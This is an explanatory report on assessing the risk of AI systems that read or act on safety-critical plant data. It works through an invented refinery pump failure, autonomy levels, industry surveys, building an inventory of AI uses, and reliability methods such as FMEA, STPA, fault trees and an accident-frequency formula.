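# Risk assessment for AI systems with access to safety-critical operational data

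## What the risk assessment covers

Risk assessment for AI systems with access to safety-critical operational data means working out how such a system could contribute to an accident, how likely that is and how bad the result would be. Safety-critical operational data, such as the pressure in a reactor vessel or the position of a train, describe a running operation and can lead to death, injury or major damage if they are wrong or misread. Some AI systems only read these data and display a summary, while others recommend what staff should do or control the equipment directly. Most of the assessment methods come from safety engineering.

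### A pump inspection that could not wait

Suppose a refinery pump moves hot, flammable liquid, and a machine-learning model uses vibration data from sensors on its bearings to estimate when it next needs an inspection. A bearing begins to wear in a way that the model's training data hardly covered, and the model rates the pump as healthy. The maintenance planner sees a recommendation to postpone this week's inspection by six weeks and accepts it. In the third week the bearing fails, the shaft shakes the seal open, and the liquid escapes and catches fire.

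The refinery is invented, but the chain of physical events is ordinary. An incident note from SAPIA, the South African petroleum industry association, traces a fire to misalignment and increased vibration that damaged a seal and bearing. At a Texas refinery in May 2023, a pump coupling failed and the resulting vibration broke a small pipe, according to the process-safety blog post *Are you carrying out vibration analysis* (2025). Escaping naphtha caught fire and killed one worker, and the company put the property damage at $829 million. The software is realistic too. At a workshop described in the OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, regulators and operators examined a proposal to run AI on live data from a large sample of plant sensors, partly to set maintenance schedules.

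The flammable liquid is the hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. It is there on good days as well as bad ones. Risk adds likelihood: the UK product safety regulator, OPSS, defines it as a function of the level of a hazard and the probability that the hazard will cause harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Risk*, splits the idea into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences might be. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, give the formal version, which goes back to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981:

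R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Here each s is an accident scenario, f its likelihood and c its consequences. "The model misses bearing wear and the planner defers the inspection" is one scenario for the pump, and "the model's server stops and nobody notices" is another. Reliability theory provides the arithmetic for calculating the risk, but a scenario nobody wrote down adds nothing to the result, however likely it is. That is why the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts hazard analysis, the search for what can go wrong and why, before the step that weighs likelihood and consequences.

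A barrier is a device or human task meant to prevent an accident or limit its consequences. The pump's barriers are the scheduled inspection, a high-vibration alarm, gas detectors and a valve that cuts off the flow. The recommendation removed the inspection. This was a hazardous error, which is an AI output that moves the operation towards harm if someone follows it. The opposite mistake, sending a fitter to a healthy pump, usually wastes little more than an afternoon.

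The error was also undetected, because no person or automated check noticed it before the planner acted on it. If a technician had felt the casing shake and objected in time, the output would still have been wrong, but the inspection would have gone ahead. An alarm in the second week would have been too late to correct the planner's decision, though it could still have prevented the fire.

Counting barriers can mislead because several supposedly separate components can fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if the alarm and the model use the same sensor, and it works loose and reads low, the model rates the pump as healthy and the alarm stays silent. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone is enough to cause the accident or stop the service. The server is a single point of failure for the advice service because it runs the model,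 which cannot make recommendations without it. The loose sensor is a single point of failure for the accident if the bearing is already wearing and every barrier in the plant depends on that sensor.

Spare equipment can also share a weakness with the equipment it backs up. ARIA, the French government's accident database, describes a plant where staff judged a leak on one pump acceptable. When the leak grew, they switched to the other pump at 6:40 a.m., and it began to leak eight minutes later. The two seals had different faults, but the operator also found that nobody had set a maximum oil temperature for starting the pumps, and that technicians had trouble detecting abnormal vibration because there was no sensor.

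### Four levels of AI involvement

How far an error travels depends on what the AI system may do with its output. The clearest scale comes from Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote under contract to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator. Applied to the pump, its four levels look like this:

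| Level | What the AI system does | The pump error at this level | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Displays data or a summary and leaves the conclusion to staff | The summary leaves out the rising bearing reading | The planner, by looking at other readings |
| Advice | Suggests an action that a person must accept | "The inspection can wait six weeks" | The planner, by refusing |
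| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a set limit, under some oversight | The system moves the inspection date without asking, by up to six weeks | A supervisor's veto, and the six-week limit |
| Full autonomy | Plans sequences of actions across several connected systems | The system cancels the inspection, takes the spare pump out of service and sends more flow through the worn one | Mostly barriers outside the AI system, such as the alarm and the valve |

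Adelard classes predictive maintenance, which is what the pump model does, as advice, a step up from information. The difference matters because a planner can usually check a displayed reading by other means, but the reasons behind a recommendation are much harder to reconstruct.

At the level of limited control, safety depends largely on the limit. If a six-week delay were harmless for every pump in any condition, the plant could tolerate any date the system chose. But such a delay is not harmless for a pump with a failing bearing, so the limit only reduces the possible damage. Adelard notes that a random number generator would also be safe within safe limits, so the limits alone do not justify using AI. With full autonomy, the assessor no longer has a complete list of possible actions. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify them all, and expects such systems to be used,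 for now, only where they have no safety significance or where outside constraints limit them.

The lower levels of access also carry risk. The pump model had read-only access to the plant's operational technology (the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment), so it could not send commands. The fire happened anyway because the planner, who could change the schedule, relied on the model's output. An assessment that considers only whether the software can control the plant omits the people who can act on its output.

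Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report, shows how easily this can be overlooked. One of its tables rates relative risk by level of autonomy alone, as low for information and advice, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. Adelard warns beside the table that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical operations. A second table leaves out autonomy and rates risk by how badly a failure would affect safety functions and whether anyone could detect it. A failure with a significant effect is rated medium if it is detectable and high if it is not. If the pump model's advice bears on a safety-critical function, its risk is therefore low in the first table and possibly high in the second. The second rating is the better guide to this case, although it leaves out how often failures occur,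 which Adelard considers hard to determine for these algorithms.

The level on paper may also differ from the level in use. In 2023 ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* brought regulators and industry together to work through, among other things, an AI system for targeting structural inspections. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, were finding about 90% of defects. The participants considered the system as an "advisor", which recommends items for inspection, and as a "supervisor", whose "no inspection needed" staff simply follow. The software sends no commands to the plant in either role, yet in the second a human judgement has disappeared. (The findings are not formal regulatory positions.)

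If a planner accepts every recommendation within seconds, the same arrangement has developed without anyone deciding on it. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice or to miss what the automation misses, show how much of this to expect. It seems wiser to set the level by watching how staff use the output than by reading the design documents.

### Wrong output, missing output and loss of service

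The AI system at the refinery can fail in three ways. It can give a wrong output, such as the advice to wait, it can give no output for this pump while working normally for the others, or the whole service can go down. A defence against one of these failures can be useless against another.

The model's output should be checked against something independent of the model to catch errors. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in an international exercise on AI monitoring of nuclear plants suggested using fixed rules or physics models for this. For the pump, a rule could block any deferral while vibration is above a set value. Such a rule will catch gross errors but miss some plausible ones because, as Adelard points out, if a conventional program could work out the right answer in every case, the plant would use that program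 instead. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this problem either. According to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the same participants concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high, and that layered barriers remain the foundation.

A missing output leaves operators nothing on the screen to question. Adelard judges that omissions can be substantially harder to identify than incorrect information. *Are your critical alarms set correctly* (2026), a blog post based on findings of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes a refinery incident in which an ordinary alarm failed in this way. Employees kept a vibrating pump running because they had no other available and believed it was safe. The vibration grew worse, but the most serious alarm never sounded because someone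 had programmed it incorrectly. If set correctly, it should have sounded on 12 March, two days before the release. Operators had also come to mistrust the pump's vibration alarms after earlier nuisance alarms, so they gave little weight to the warnings they did get.

The defence here is a safeguard that acts whether or not the AI system produces an output. Flehmig and colleagues describe a liquid hydrogen loading facility where an AI system predicts whether the gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, and warns the control room. If it misses the danger, the operators lose the early warning, but an automatic shutdown still triggers when the gas reaches that concentration. A maximum interval between inspections, which no recommendation can extend, would similarly protect the pump. It also helps to require the system to post a dated result for every pump, so that a missing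 result is noticeable and isn't taken to mean the pump is healthy.

Missing data can also lead to wrong conclusions later. The CSB (2018) describes how Chevron inspected a few locations on a steel pipe, all of which turned out to be high in silicon and therefore unrepresentative. Based on those inspections, the company rejected several internal recommendations to replace the pipe with a steel less prone to corrosion. An AI system reading the same inspection records would have been missing the same data.

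Loss of the whole service is usually the easiest of these events to notice. Its consequences depend on the fallback, which is the manual or non-AI way of working that staff use when the AI system is unavailable or distrusted. Adelard considers a conventional backup system unlikely for most AI functions, so people would have to take over. At the refinery, those people are technicians with handheld vibration meters. If the plant let them go when it bought the model, nobody is left to carry out the fallback procedures.

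The defences can also work against each other. A second copy of the model on another server protects against loss of service, but it will repeat the same wrong advice about the bearing. A strict filter that suppresses doubtful recommendations reduces wrong outputs but increases missing ones. An assessor who records all these failures under one heading, "AI failure", will probably credit the plant with protection it does not have.

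### The questions and the evidence for them

An assessment has to answer five questions about a particular system in a particular place. The first is which AI systems have access to the data, what they may do with it, and who relies on the result. Surveys and inventories can help answer this, but their accuracy depends on how well the organisation knows its own software. For example, the pump model might be part of a maintenance package that nobody on site thinks of as AI.

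The assessment then identifies what can go wrong, including which barriers share a sensor, a server or a model. Reliability theory shows how such failures combine, but the input figures must come from other sources. The assessor should assume from the start that errors will occur. The National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that designers must take this into account.

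The risk assessment covers whether people or automated checks would notice an error, and what harm would follow. Controlled experiments provide the most direct evidence on who would notice, because researchers can plant errors and count how many the participants catch. However, laboratory conditions differ from those facing a planner at the end of a night shift. Accident investigations describe real harm in detail, but they start from cases that went badly, so they cannot show how often errors pass harmlessly.

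The last question is when to repeat the assessment. A model can lose accuracy as operating data become less like the data it was trained or tested on. Engineers call this drift, and studies that follow deployed systems over time show how quickly it happens. Deliberate changes are also a reason to reassess. Adelard warns that retraining a model can alter its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change, so a fix for one type of bearing may worsen the results for another. Expert guidance is relevant to all five questions. It records what experienced regulators and engineers recommend, often before anyone has measured whether the recommendations work.

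## Surveys and inventories of AI systems with access to safety-critical data

Regulators are still finding out which AI systems the companies they oversee use. On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, starting within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned the utility regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they know the state's utilities use AI, but that the extent is not public. The officials ask about power-plant maintenance, metering, outside vendors and the level of human oversight of each system.

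Until the utilities answer, most of the numbers come from surveys, many of them run or sponsored by companies that sell security products to these industries.

### How many organisations use AI

The survey closest to the question of access is from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control in their operational technology (OT). The figure does not distinguish a trial on one pump from a system that has helped run a whole unit for years. The article gives no sample size. SANS's announcement of the results, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), carries a sponsor's credit and names a co-presenter from OPSWAT, a security company.

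Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could do so, so the true share is between 26% and 52% if all the definite answers are correct. This uncertainty arises because different companies typically supply the AI platform, host it in the cloud, and make the automation equipment it reaches. Help Net Security reports SANS's finding that none of these companies documents whether the combined setup can send commands.

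A July 2026 survey by Takepoint Research on AI for OT cybersecurity shows how much the wording of a question matters. 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning such AI, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function. For AI agents, which can take actions on their own, 16.2% had reached a pilot or proof of concept and 5.0% production. The figures come from Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release that does not give the number of respondents. Nozomi and BlastWave, which both sell OT security, sponsored the survey with the trade publication Industrial Cyber. The results concern tools that defend industrial networks, so they don't carry over to AI for pump maintenance or process control.

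Palo Alto Networks, another security company, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at large infrastructure operators. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that only 19% used AI in four or more operational areas, which include process optimisation and predictive maintenance. Because this figure depends on the number of areas where AI is used, it includes an operator with harmless dashboards in four areas but excludes one whose only AI system adjusts furnace temperatures.

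For electricity and oil and gas, the evidence is mostly descriptive. S&P Global (2026) surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies and describes adoption as aggressive and wide-ranging, though not always planned or well managed. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers current and potential applications together, including real-time recommendations to control-room operators. Counting them all as working systems would overestimate daily use.

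Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) draws on 1,000 operational leaders in 19 countries and 21 industries. Cisco, which sells industrial networking equipment, describes 2025 as a year of experiments and expects many organisations to move from pilots to production in 2026. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is already moving into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a process and adjusts it. He describes early adopters, some of whom are exploring AI agents at battery, solar and wind farms, but does not say how many there are. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks.

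It is harder to tell how widely AI is used in nuclear power, transport and hospitals. The nuclear regulators' exercises described earlier examined proposed systems, so they are evidence of what operators want to do, not of how many do it. Figures pooled from 21 industries are of little use for estimating AI use in railway signalling. For hospitals, the US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. A hospital can check its purchases against the list, but it still has to find out which wards use the devices and for which decisions.

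### Where AI sits on the Purdue model

The Purdue model ranks industrial systems by their distance from the physical process, from field devices at Level 0 to business networks at Levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries, maps typical AI uses to these levels. The last column adds the refinery from the previous section.

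| Level | What is there | Typical AI use | At the refinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mostly a source of data for AI elsewhere | The vibration sensor on the bearing |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate a process | Compact models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep a safe state | The controller that sets the pump's speed |
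| 2: Local supervisory | Control-room screens and the systems behind them | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | The high-vibration alarm display |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians, which are databases of past readings, and production management systems | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators | The model that rates the pump as healthy |
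| 4 and 5: Business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents that organise work, and analysis of exported plant data | The planner's work-order software |

Predictive models are typical of Levels 0 to 3, while large language models are more typical of Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

The model describes where a system is connected, not how much it may decide. A small AI model on a Level 1 controller might only raise a flag for an operator, while an agent at Level 4 might rearrange the week's maintenance without asking anyone. Security staff have good reason to care about the level, since an attacker who takes over a business computer usually has further to go to reach a valve, but that distance offers much less protection against accidents caused by bad advice.

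One postponed inspection was enough at the refinery, and software on the business network can postpone several jobs at once. For example, an agent at Level 4 that groups jobs to save travel time could postpone both the pump inspection and the calibration of the gas detectors beside the pump. This would weaken two barriers even though the agent sent no commands to the plant.

A summary can have a similar effect in a control room. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a tool called aLLarMa that lets grid operators ask questions about alarms in plain English. It also ranks alarms and produces structured summaries, and EPRI promotes it as a way to respond faster. The tool is available for testing, which doesn't establish that control rooms rely on it. If operators did rely on such a ranking, an important alarm ranked near the bottom would get their attention late, even though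 it was still on the original screen.

Exported data affect a plant by the most indirect route. Suppose an engineer exports six months of hourly vibration averages and asks a language model to propose a new alarm limit. In one of those hours, the pump vibrated at 3 mm/s for 59 minutes and at 12 mm/s for one. The average is 3.15 mm/s, which almost completely hides the spike, so the model proposes the wrong limit. The engineer enters it into the alarm system at the next shutdown. The model's output has then changed one of the plant's safety barriers, even though the model has no access to the plant. The export is also a security risk because, as CISA warns, centralised operational data can help attackers plan more precise damage.

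### Building the inventory

An organisation that wants to list its AI systems can rarely start from a complete list of its equipment. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports a Honeywell survey of 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure, conducted in May and June 2026. Only 21% reported a complete inventory of what was connected to their networks. Among respondents who had been through a significant incident, 42% of those with a comprehensive or substantial inventory were running again within six hours, compared with 25% of those with a weaker one. A better inventory may speed recovery because staff cannot isolate a device they don't know about, but the weaker group had only 91 members, and organisations with good inventories may also do many other things well.

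Since the list of software will have gaps, it makes more sense to begin with the hazards and work outwards:

1. List the decisions that keep each hazard under control, such as when to inspect the pump and when to shut it down.
2. Follow the data behind each decision from the sensor to every program, file and person that receives them. Note the Purdue level at each stop, and mark every place where software predicts, ranks, summarises or recommends something.
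3. Ask the suppliers of the marked software, in writing, whether a trained model produces any of the output.
4. Ask the people who take the decisions what they actually look at, including spreadsheets, phones and chatbots.
5. Test what each system can reach, using its own account and a copy of the plant's network where possible.
6. Write one record for each use of an AI system. A model that both schedules inspections and orders spare parts needs two, because different people act on the results and a mistake has different consequences.
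7. Lay the records side by side and look for shared sensors, servers and suppliers, which are candidates for common-cause failure.

Each record should state whether the use is a pilot or part of daily work, along with its level of AI involvement. The remaining fields might look like this for the pump model:

| Field | Entry | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | Bearing vibration, from the sensor that also feeds the alarm | Compare the configured sensors with the readings that actually arrive |
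| Systems it can change | None directly; it posts recommendations in the work-order software | Attempt a harmless change from its account on a test system |
| Who acts on the output | The maintenance planner | Watch the planner work through a batch of recommendations |
| Time available to correct an error | 15 days | Ask the reliability engineer how fast worn bearings fail |
| Fallback | Technicians with handheld vibration meters | Switch the model off and have them complete a full round |
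| Model supplier | The maintenance-software vendor and the firm that trained its model | Ask the vendor who can update the model, and when |
| What depends on the output | Inspection dates, spare-parts orders and the monthly reliability report | Ask who would notice if the output stopped |

Suppose the bearing would fail 18 days after the wrong recommendation, and the plant needs three days to find a crew and replace it. Somebody then has to notice the error within 15 days. A weekly review of postponed inspections would happen in that time, but a monthly one might not. Nobody knows the date of failure in advance, so the assessor should use the shortest credible time between detectable wear and failure.

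Other systems leave far less time to catch an error. If an AI system can change a setpoint, the target value for something like temperature or pressure, it could choose a value that exceeds what the equipment can handle. It could also change the value too fast for the process and trigger an unplanned shutdown. A planner who reads a report on Monday morning can't prevent either problem, so the value needs an automated check.

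The list of what depends on a system's output is the easiest field to leave incomplete, because it extends beyond the people who use the software. If a model that monitors pumps rates every pump as healthy for a year, a spare-parts buyer who has never heard of the model may let the stock of bearings run down. The model also depends on other equipment. If a chiller fails, the servers it cools can shut down, along with any model running on them, so the chiller belongs in the record even though it is not an AI component.

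### AI that a list of software leaves out

Plants often acquire AI through products they already own. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from CSDET, an energy-technology centre at Idaho National Laboratory, describes an analysis of how vendors are building AI into grid management products, including the systems that monitor and control the grid in real time. A utility could acquire a new AI function through a routine software update, without a purchase order that would alert staff. It helps to ask the vendor which functions use a trained model, whether the utility can switch them off, where the model runs, and whether the vendor will give notice before changing it.

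The record should also cover whether the supplier is likely to stay in business. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that 58% of respondents to SANS's 2026 survey on industrial security would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. The question was about automation vendors in general, but Lee raises the same worry about AI suppliers, some of which might not survive a market downturn, and advises operators to ask what continuity commitments they are getting.

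Staff can also give an AI system access to safety-critical data by pasting an alarm list into a general chatbot, which no network diagram will show. Direct evidence about this habit in control rooms is scarce, but security operations centres, whose analysts watch for cyberattacks, offer a rough comparison. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of the centres used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Elastic, which sells security software, warns about analysts who turn to AI on their own and don't validate the answers. The 444 respondents came mainly from cybersecurity, banking, technology and government (SANS, 2026), so the percentages are not suitable for an assessment of a refinery.

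For a chatbot, a useful record describes which data staff usually paste in, which decisions the answers inform and whether anybody checks those answers. Staff are more likely to be honest if the person asking isn't also looking for someone to discipline. If an organization bans chatbots without approving an alternative, staff may just use them on their personal phones, where that use is harder to find.

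An AI system's actual access can differ from its documented access. A pump model's contract may specify read-only access, while the account it uses belongs to an older program and also allows changes to alarm limits. A model that writes only to a maintenance database can still affect the plant if a second program takes instructions from that database. Access can also be narrower than planned. A model permitted to read 40 sensors may be receiving data from only 37, and if it fills the gaps with old values, its output will look complete.

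The assessor should therefore compare the written permissions with the account settings, and both with a log of what the system did over, say, a month. Many plants will lack such a log. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), SANS's survey of the previous year, reports that only 13% of organisations had fully implemented advanced controls on remote access, such as recording each session.

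### How long staff could work manually

The best-known figure on manual operation comes from a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition cites the survey in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report with 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

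The 15% figure and the 48-hour limit both match SANS's 2026 State of ICS/OT Security survey, the ninth in an annual series on industrial control systems. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) gives the fuller result. SANS surveyed 696 practitioners and asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control. While 15% said they could, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% covers every other answer, including no. The 15% figure therefore does not mean that the other 85% of plants would have to stop.

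The question also concerned the loss of central control, which is a much harder test than the loss of an AI system. A refinery whose maintenance model fails still has its screens, controllers and alarms. But a refinery could pass SANS's test and still have nobody left who can inspect a pump with a handheld meter. The 15% figure is a reason to test the fallback for each AI system, but it can't replace the results of those tests.

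SANS asked a smaller group of security chiefs a related question, and they were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attack compromised all of the company's IT, with 62% expecting to rely temporarily on manual controls and 38% expecting to run indefinitely on isolated control systems. Losing the company's IT is different from losing central control of the plant, so the two groups' answers do not directly contradict each other. But only 14% of the chiefs reported routine technical validation. They said that 83% of their discussion-based exercises required IT security staff to attend, while 58% required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators.

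A 2023 SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. A plan that works for a few hours can still fail after several days if it depends on one or two experienced people, who will need to sleep. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a third were deploying AI or automation tools to cope with possible staff shortages. If those tools replace experienced operators, the plant will need its fallback plan more and have fewer people to carry it out.

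### What self-reported surveys miss

Survey answers depend partly on the respondents' jobs. Help Net Security describes the 696 practitioners as the people who would run the manual controls, whereas Infosecurity Magazine describes nearly 700 IT and security professionals. Christopher reports that the four most common roles among the previous year's 330 respondents were all in security, which supports the second description. If the 2026 sample was similar, some of the 40% who did not know may work at plants where a shift supervisor could have answered.

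The 696 respondents chose to answer the security survey, so their plants are not a random sample, and no formula can be used to calculate how far their answers differ from everyone else's. A larger self-selected sample would have the same problem. If the sample had been random, the 15% figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

Respondents may also disagree about what to count. CISA treats statistical modelling as a kind of AI and notes that critical infrastructure has used such methods for many years. One engineer might therefore report a twenty-year-old forecasting program that another would leave out. Neither can report a model that a vendor added in an update without telling them, so some of the systems most in need of assessment are missing from the totals.

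Even an accurate count gives every organisation the same weight. A warehouse that uses AI to plan its lighting and a chemical plant that uses it to set reactor temperatures each add one to the total. To tell them apart, someone has to trace each AI output to the equipment it can affect. Nozomi Networks reports that only 11.9% of respondents in the Takepoint survey had done this formally for AI decisions that might directly affect equipment, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running.

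## Reliability theory on single points of failure and undetected errors

Once an inventory shows which AI systems can affect which equipment, the assessor's next job is to find the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident and estimate how often they would occur. Reliability theory, the study of how and how often systems fail, has methods for both. Engineers developed most of them for valves, relays and other hardware that wears out or breaks. They are harder to apply to AI, because an AI system can run exactly as its makers built it and still recommend something dangerous.

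### Failure mode and effects analysis and STPA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst lists every component, writes down each way it can fail and traces the effect on the plant. For the refinery pump, part of the result might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | How staff would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor | Reads low | The model rates a worn pump as healthy and the alarm stays silent | A handheld reading disagrees |
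| Model server | Stops | No new recommendations | The dates on the planner's screen are old |
| High-vibration alarm | Limit set too high | The operator gets no warning | A test with a simulated signal |
| Cut-off valve | Sticks open | Liquid keeps feeding the fire | A test closure |

The table has no row for the wrong recommendation that led to the refinery fire. The sensor read correctly, the server was running and the model processed its data without a fault, so an analyst who counts only breakdowns as failures will leave that row out.

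Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe HAZOP, a method in which analysts ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. They suggest that AI may need extra prompts, such as "is biased" or "is a lie". The prompt "wrong" would probably lead an analyst to add the missing row to the FMEA table. But FMEA considers failures one at a time, so the wrong recommendation and the silent alarm would be in separate rows, and the table would not show that together they start a fire.

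System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control instead of parts. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a fire, and the hazard is a pump running with a failing bearing.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information they get back. The planner controls the inspection dates, and sees little about the pump except the model's rating.
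3. For each control action, describe when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time or to keep it up for too long. Postponing an inspection is unsafe while the bearing is wearing.
4. Work out how a competent person could come to do that. The planner postpones because the model rates the pump as healthy and no other reading is on the screen.

STPA produces a requirement, for example that the planner must see a recent handheld reading before postponing anything. The analysis does not depend on a component failing, so it suits an AI system that works as built but gives wrong advice.

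Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that work correctly interact in a way nobody anticipated. They classify Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as system failures or a mixture of the two. They argue that analysts often miss system failures by considering only the equipment and leaving out the people and organisations that use it. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. These two applications suggest that STPA can find overlooked hazards, but they are weak evidence that it would find more than a careful FMEA.

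STPA does not estimate how often unsafe control actions will occur. An analyst can identify sixty of them and have no way to tell which will happen this decade. The older methods also remain useful for analysing ordinary component failures, since Bloomfield and Rushby consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of them. It seems sensible to use STPA to find how advice could mislead people, then add those findings to a fault tree that also covers the hardware.

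### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, writes its causes below it, and joins them with an AND where the event needs all of them or an OR where any one is enough. Suppose the pump's bearing is already wearing, and only the inspection and the high-vibration alarm could stop the pump in time. The top event is "the pump runs until the bearing fails", and it needs two things to go wrong:

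- The inspection doesn't happen, because the model misjudges the bearing (M) or the sensor reads low (S).
- The alarm stays silent, because someone set its limit wrongly (A) or the sensor reads low (S).

Top event = (M or S) and (A or S)

A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one failure leaves a group that does not cause the event. Multiplying out the expression gives four combinations: M with A, M with S, S with A, and S with itself. S alone causes the top event, so the combinations that add M or A to it are not minimal. The minimal cut sets are therefore {S} and {M, A}.

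A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member, meaning that the failure of one component is enough to make the system fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft. They call the 737 MAX crashes an egregious example of getting the safety requirements wrong, because the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing.

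A fault tree can include bad advice from a working model, represented here by M, but only if the analyst has thought of it. It also treats M as something that either happens or doesn't. If a planner checks fewer recommendations every month because the last two hundred were fine, the tree doesn't show the resulting change in risk.

### The accident-frequency formula

Suppose the refinery's model makes 2,000 recommendations a year and 1 in 200 is a hazardous error, which makes 10 errors a year. If the planner and the automated checks catch 80% of them, staff act on two. Many of those do no harm, perhaps because the bearing lasts until the next inspection anyway. If one in ten leads to a situation in which the remaining barriers have to work, that happens 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. If the barriers fail on 1 occasion in 100, the result is 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years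 on average. All these figures are invented, but the calculation is general:

F = N × e × (1 − d) × c × p

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Accidents per year | 0.002 |
| N | Recommendations per year | 2,000 |
| e | Hazardous error rate | 0.005 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.8 |
| c | Chance that an acted-on error calls on the barriers | 0.1 |
| p | The barriers' probability of failure on demand | 0.01 |

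Each safeguard should be counted only once. If the assessor counts the vibration alarm both as a check that catches errors and as a barrier, the estimated probability of the accident will be too low.

Here p is a probability per demand because a barrier acts only when another system gets into trouble. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend this measure for such safety systems, for example the emergency shutdown system of a reactor. They prefer a failure rate over time for a system that actively controls a dangerous process. For an AI system that adjusts a furnace every second, the assessment should therefore use hazardous errors per hour instead of N × e.

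Under the formula, even a fall in the detection rate from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors that staff act on, and so doubles the accidents. This is why the controlled experiments on detection in the next section matter. The number of sites matters too. One accident in 500 years may be acceptable for a single refinery, but a vendor who sells the same model to 500 such refineries should expect about one accident a year.

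The multiplication is always correct if each figure applies to the cases left after the earlier steps. The value of p should then be the probability that the barriers fail when the model was wrong and nobody noticed. Plants rarely have that number, only the failure probability from routine tests. Anyone who uses the test figure assumes independence, meaning that the barriers are no more likely to fail just after the model has been wrong. Similarly, a detection rate from a trial with obvious errors is right for the formula only if people catch subtle errors equally often.

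The loose sensor shows how much the assumption can understate the risk. If the sensor causes 5% of the undetected errors that the barriers have to stop, and also disables the barriers, then p is 1 in those cases and still 0.01 in the rest. The average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. The accident frequency rises to 0.012 a year, or one in 84 years instead of one in 500.

### Faults that stay hidden

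The formula treats every recommendation as an independent chance of error, but some faults persist. If an update makes the model ignore one type of bearing, every recommendation about those bearings is suspect until someone finds the fault. A year of weekly recommendations for a pump with such bearings repeats one mistake 52 times, so the planner does not get 52 separate chances to notice something odd.

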